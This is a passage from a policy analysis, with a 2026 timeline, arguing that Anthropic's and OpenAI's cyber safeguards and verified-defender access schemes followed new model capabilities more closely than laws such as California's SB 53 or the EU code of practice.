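| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 5 February 2026 | | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 9 June 2026 | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with a larger safety margin |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends both models, then adds a classifier |
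| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with exploit creation blocked |
| 6 October 2026 | | Anthropic introduces three access tiers |

The changes coincided more closely with new models than with new laws. OpenAI launched its scheme five weeks after SB 53 took effect, but did so alongside what it called its most cyber-capable model so far. Fable 5's larger margin also came with a more capable model, and OpenAI restricted Astra after finding that it could hack well-defended systems. SB 53 was in force throughout and may have had a steady influence, but the timing provides no evidence of one.

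The companies' stated reasons are consistent with this. The Frontier Model Forum explains its members' frameworks by citing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made voluntarily in 2024. Its account of their cyber thresholds and safeguards does not mention SB 53 or the EU code. Anthropic mentions neither in its descriptions of Fable 5's classifiers and of its verification programme, where it refers to its own usage policy. OpenAI attributed Astra's restrictions to its own "Critical" rating.

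The Forum's summary does not show whether each company's full framework cites these laws. A citation would prove little about why a company adopted a safeguard, because the company might mention SB 53 only to show that it complies. An internal memo giving legal advice as the reason for a safeguard would be better evidence, as would two versions of a framework with an explanation of the change.

The EU code's examples of safeguards resemble what the companies do, but this may be because the companies influenced the code, as Hugging Face's complaint about the first draft's list of risks suggests. Some refusals also predate the state bills, as disclose.io accepts.

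Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their rules for verified defenders while SB 53 was in force and after the Commission had gained its enforcement powers. This is evidence against the claim that these laws give developers a reason never to relax their safeguards. OpenAI released its more permissive cyber model in August. In early September, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Five weeks later, individual researchers could apply for Defense Access to the same model.

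Neither company opened exploit work to unverified users. SB 53 could make it harder to do so, because a developer whose framework requires identity checks for such work would have to publicly justify dropping them. The law would reinforce a restriction the companies chose themselves, and this would most affect researchers who cannot or will not verify their identity.
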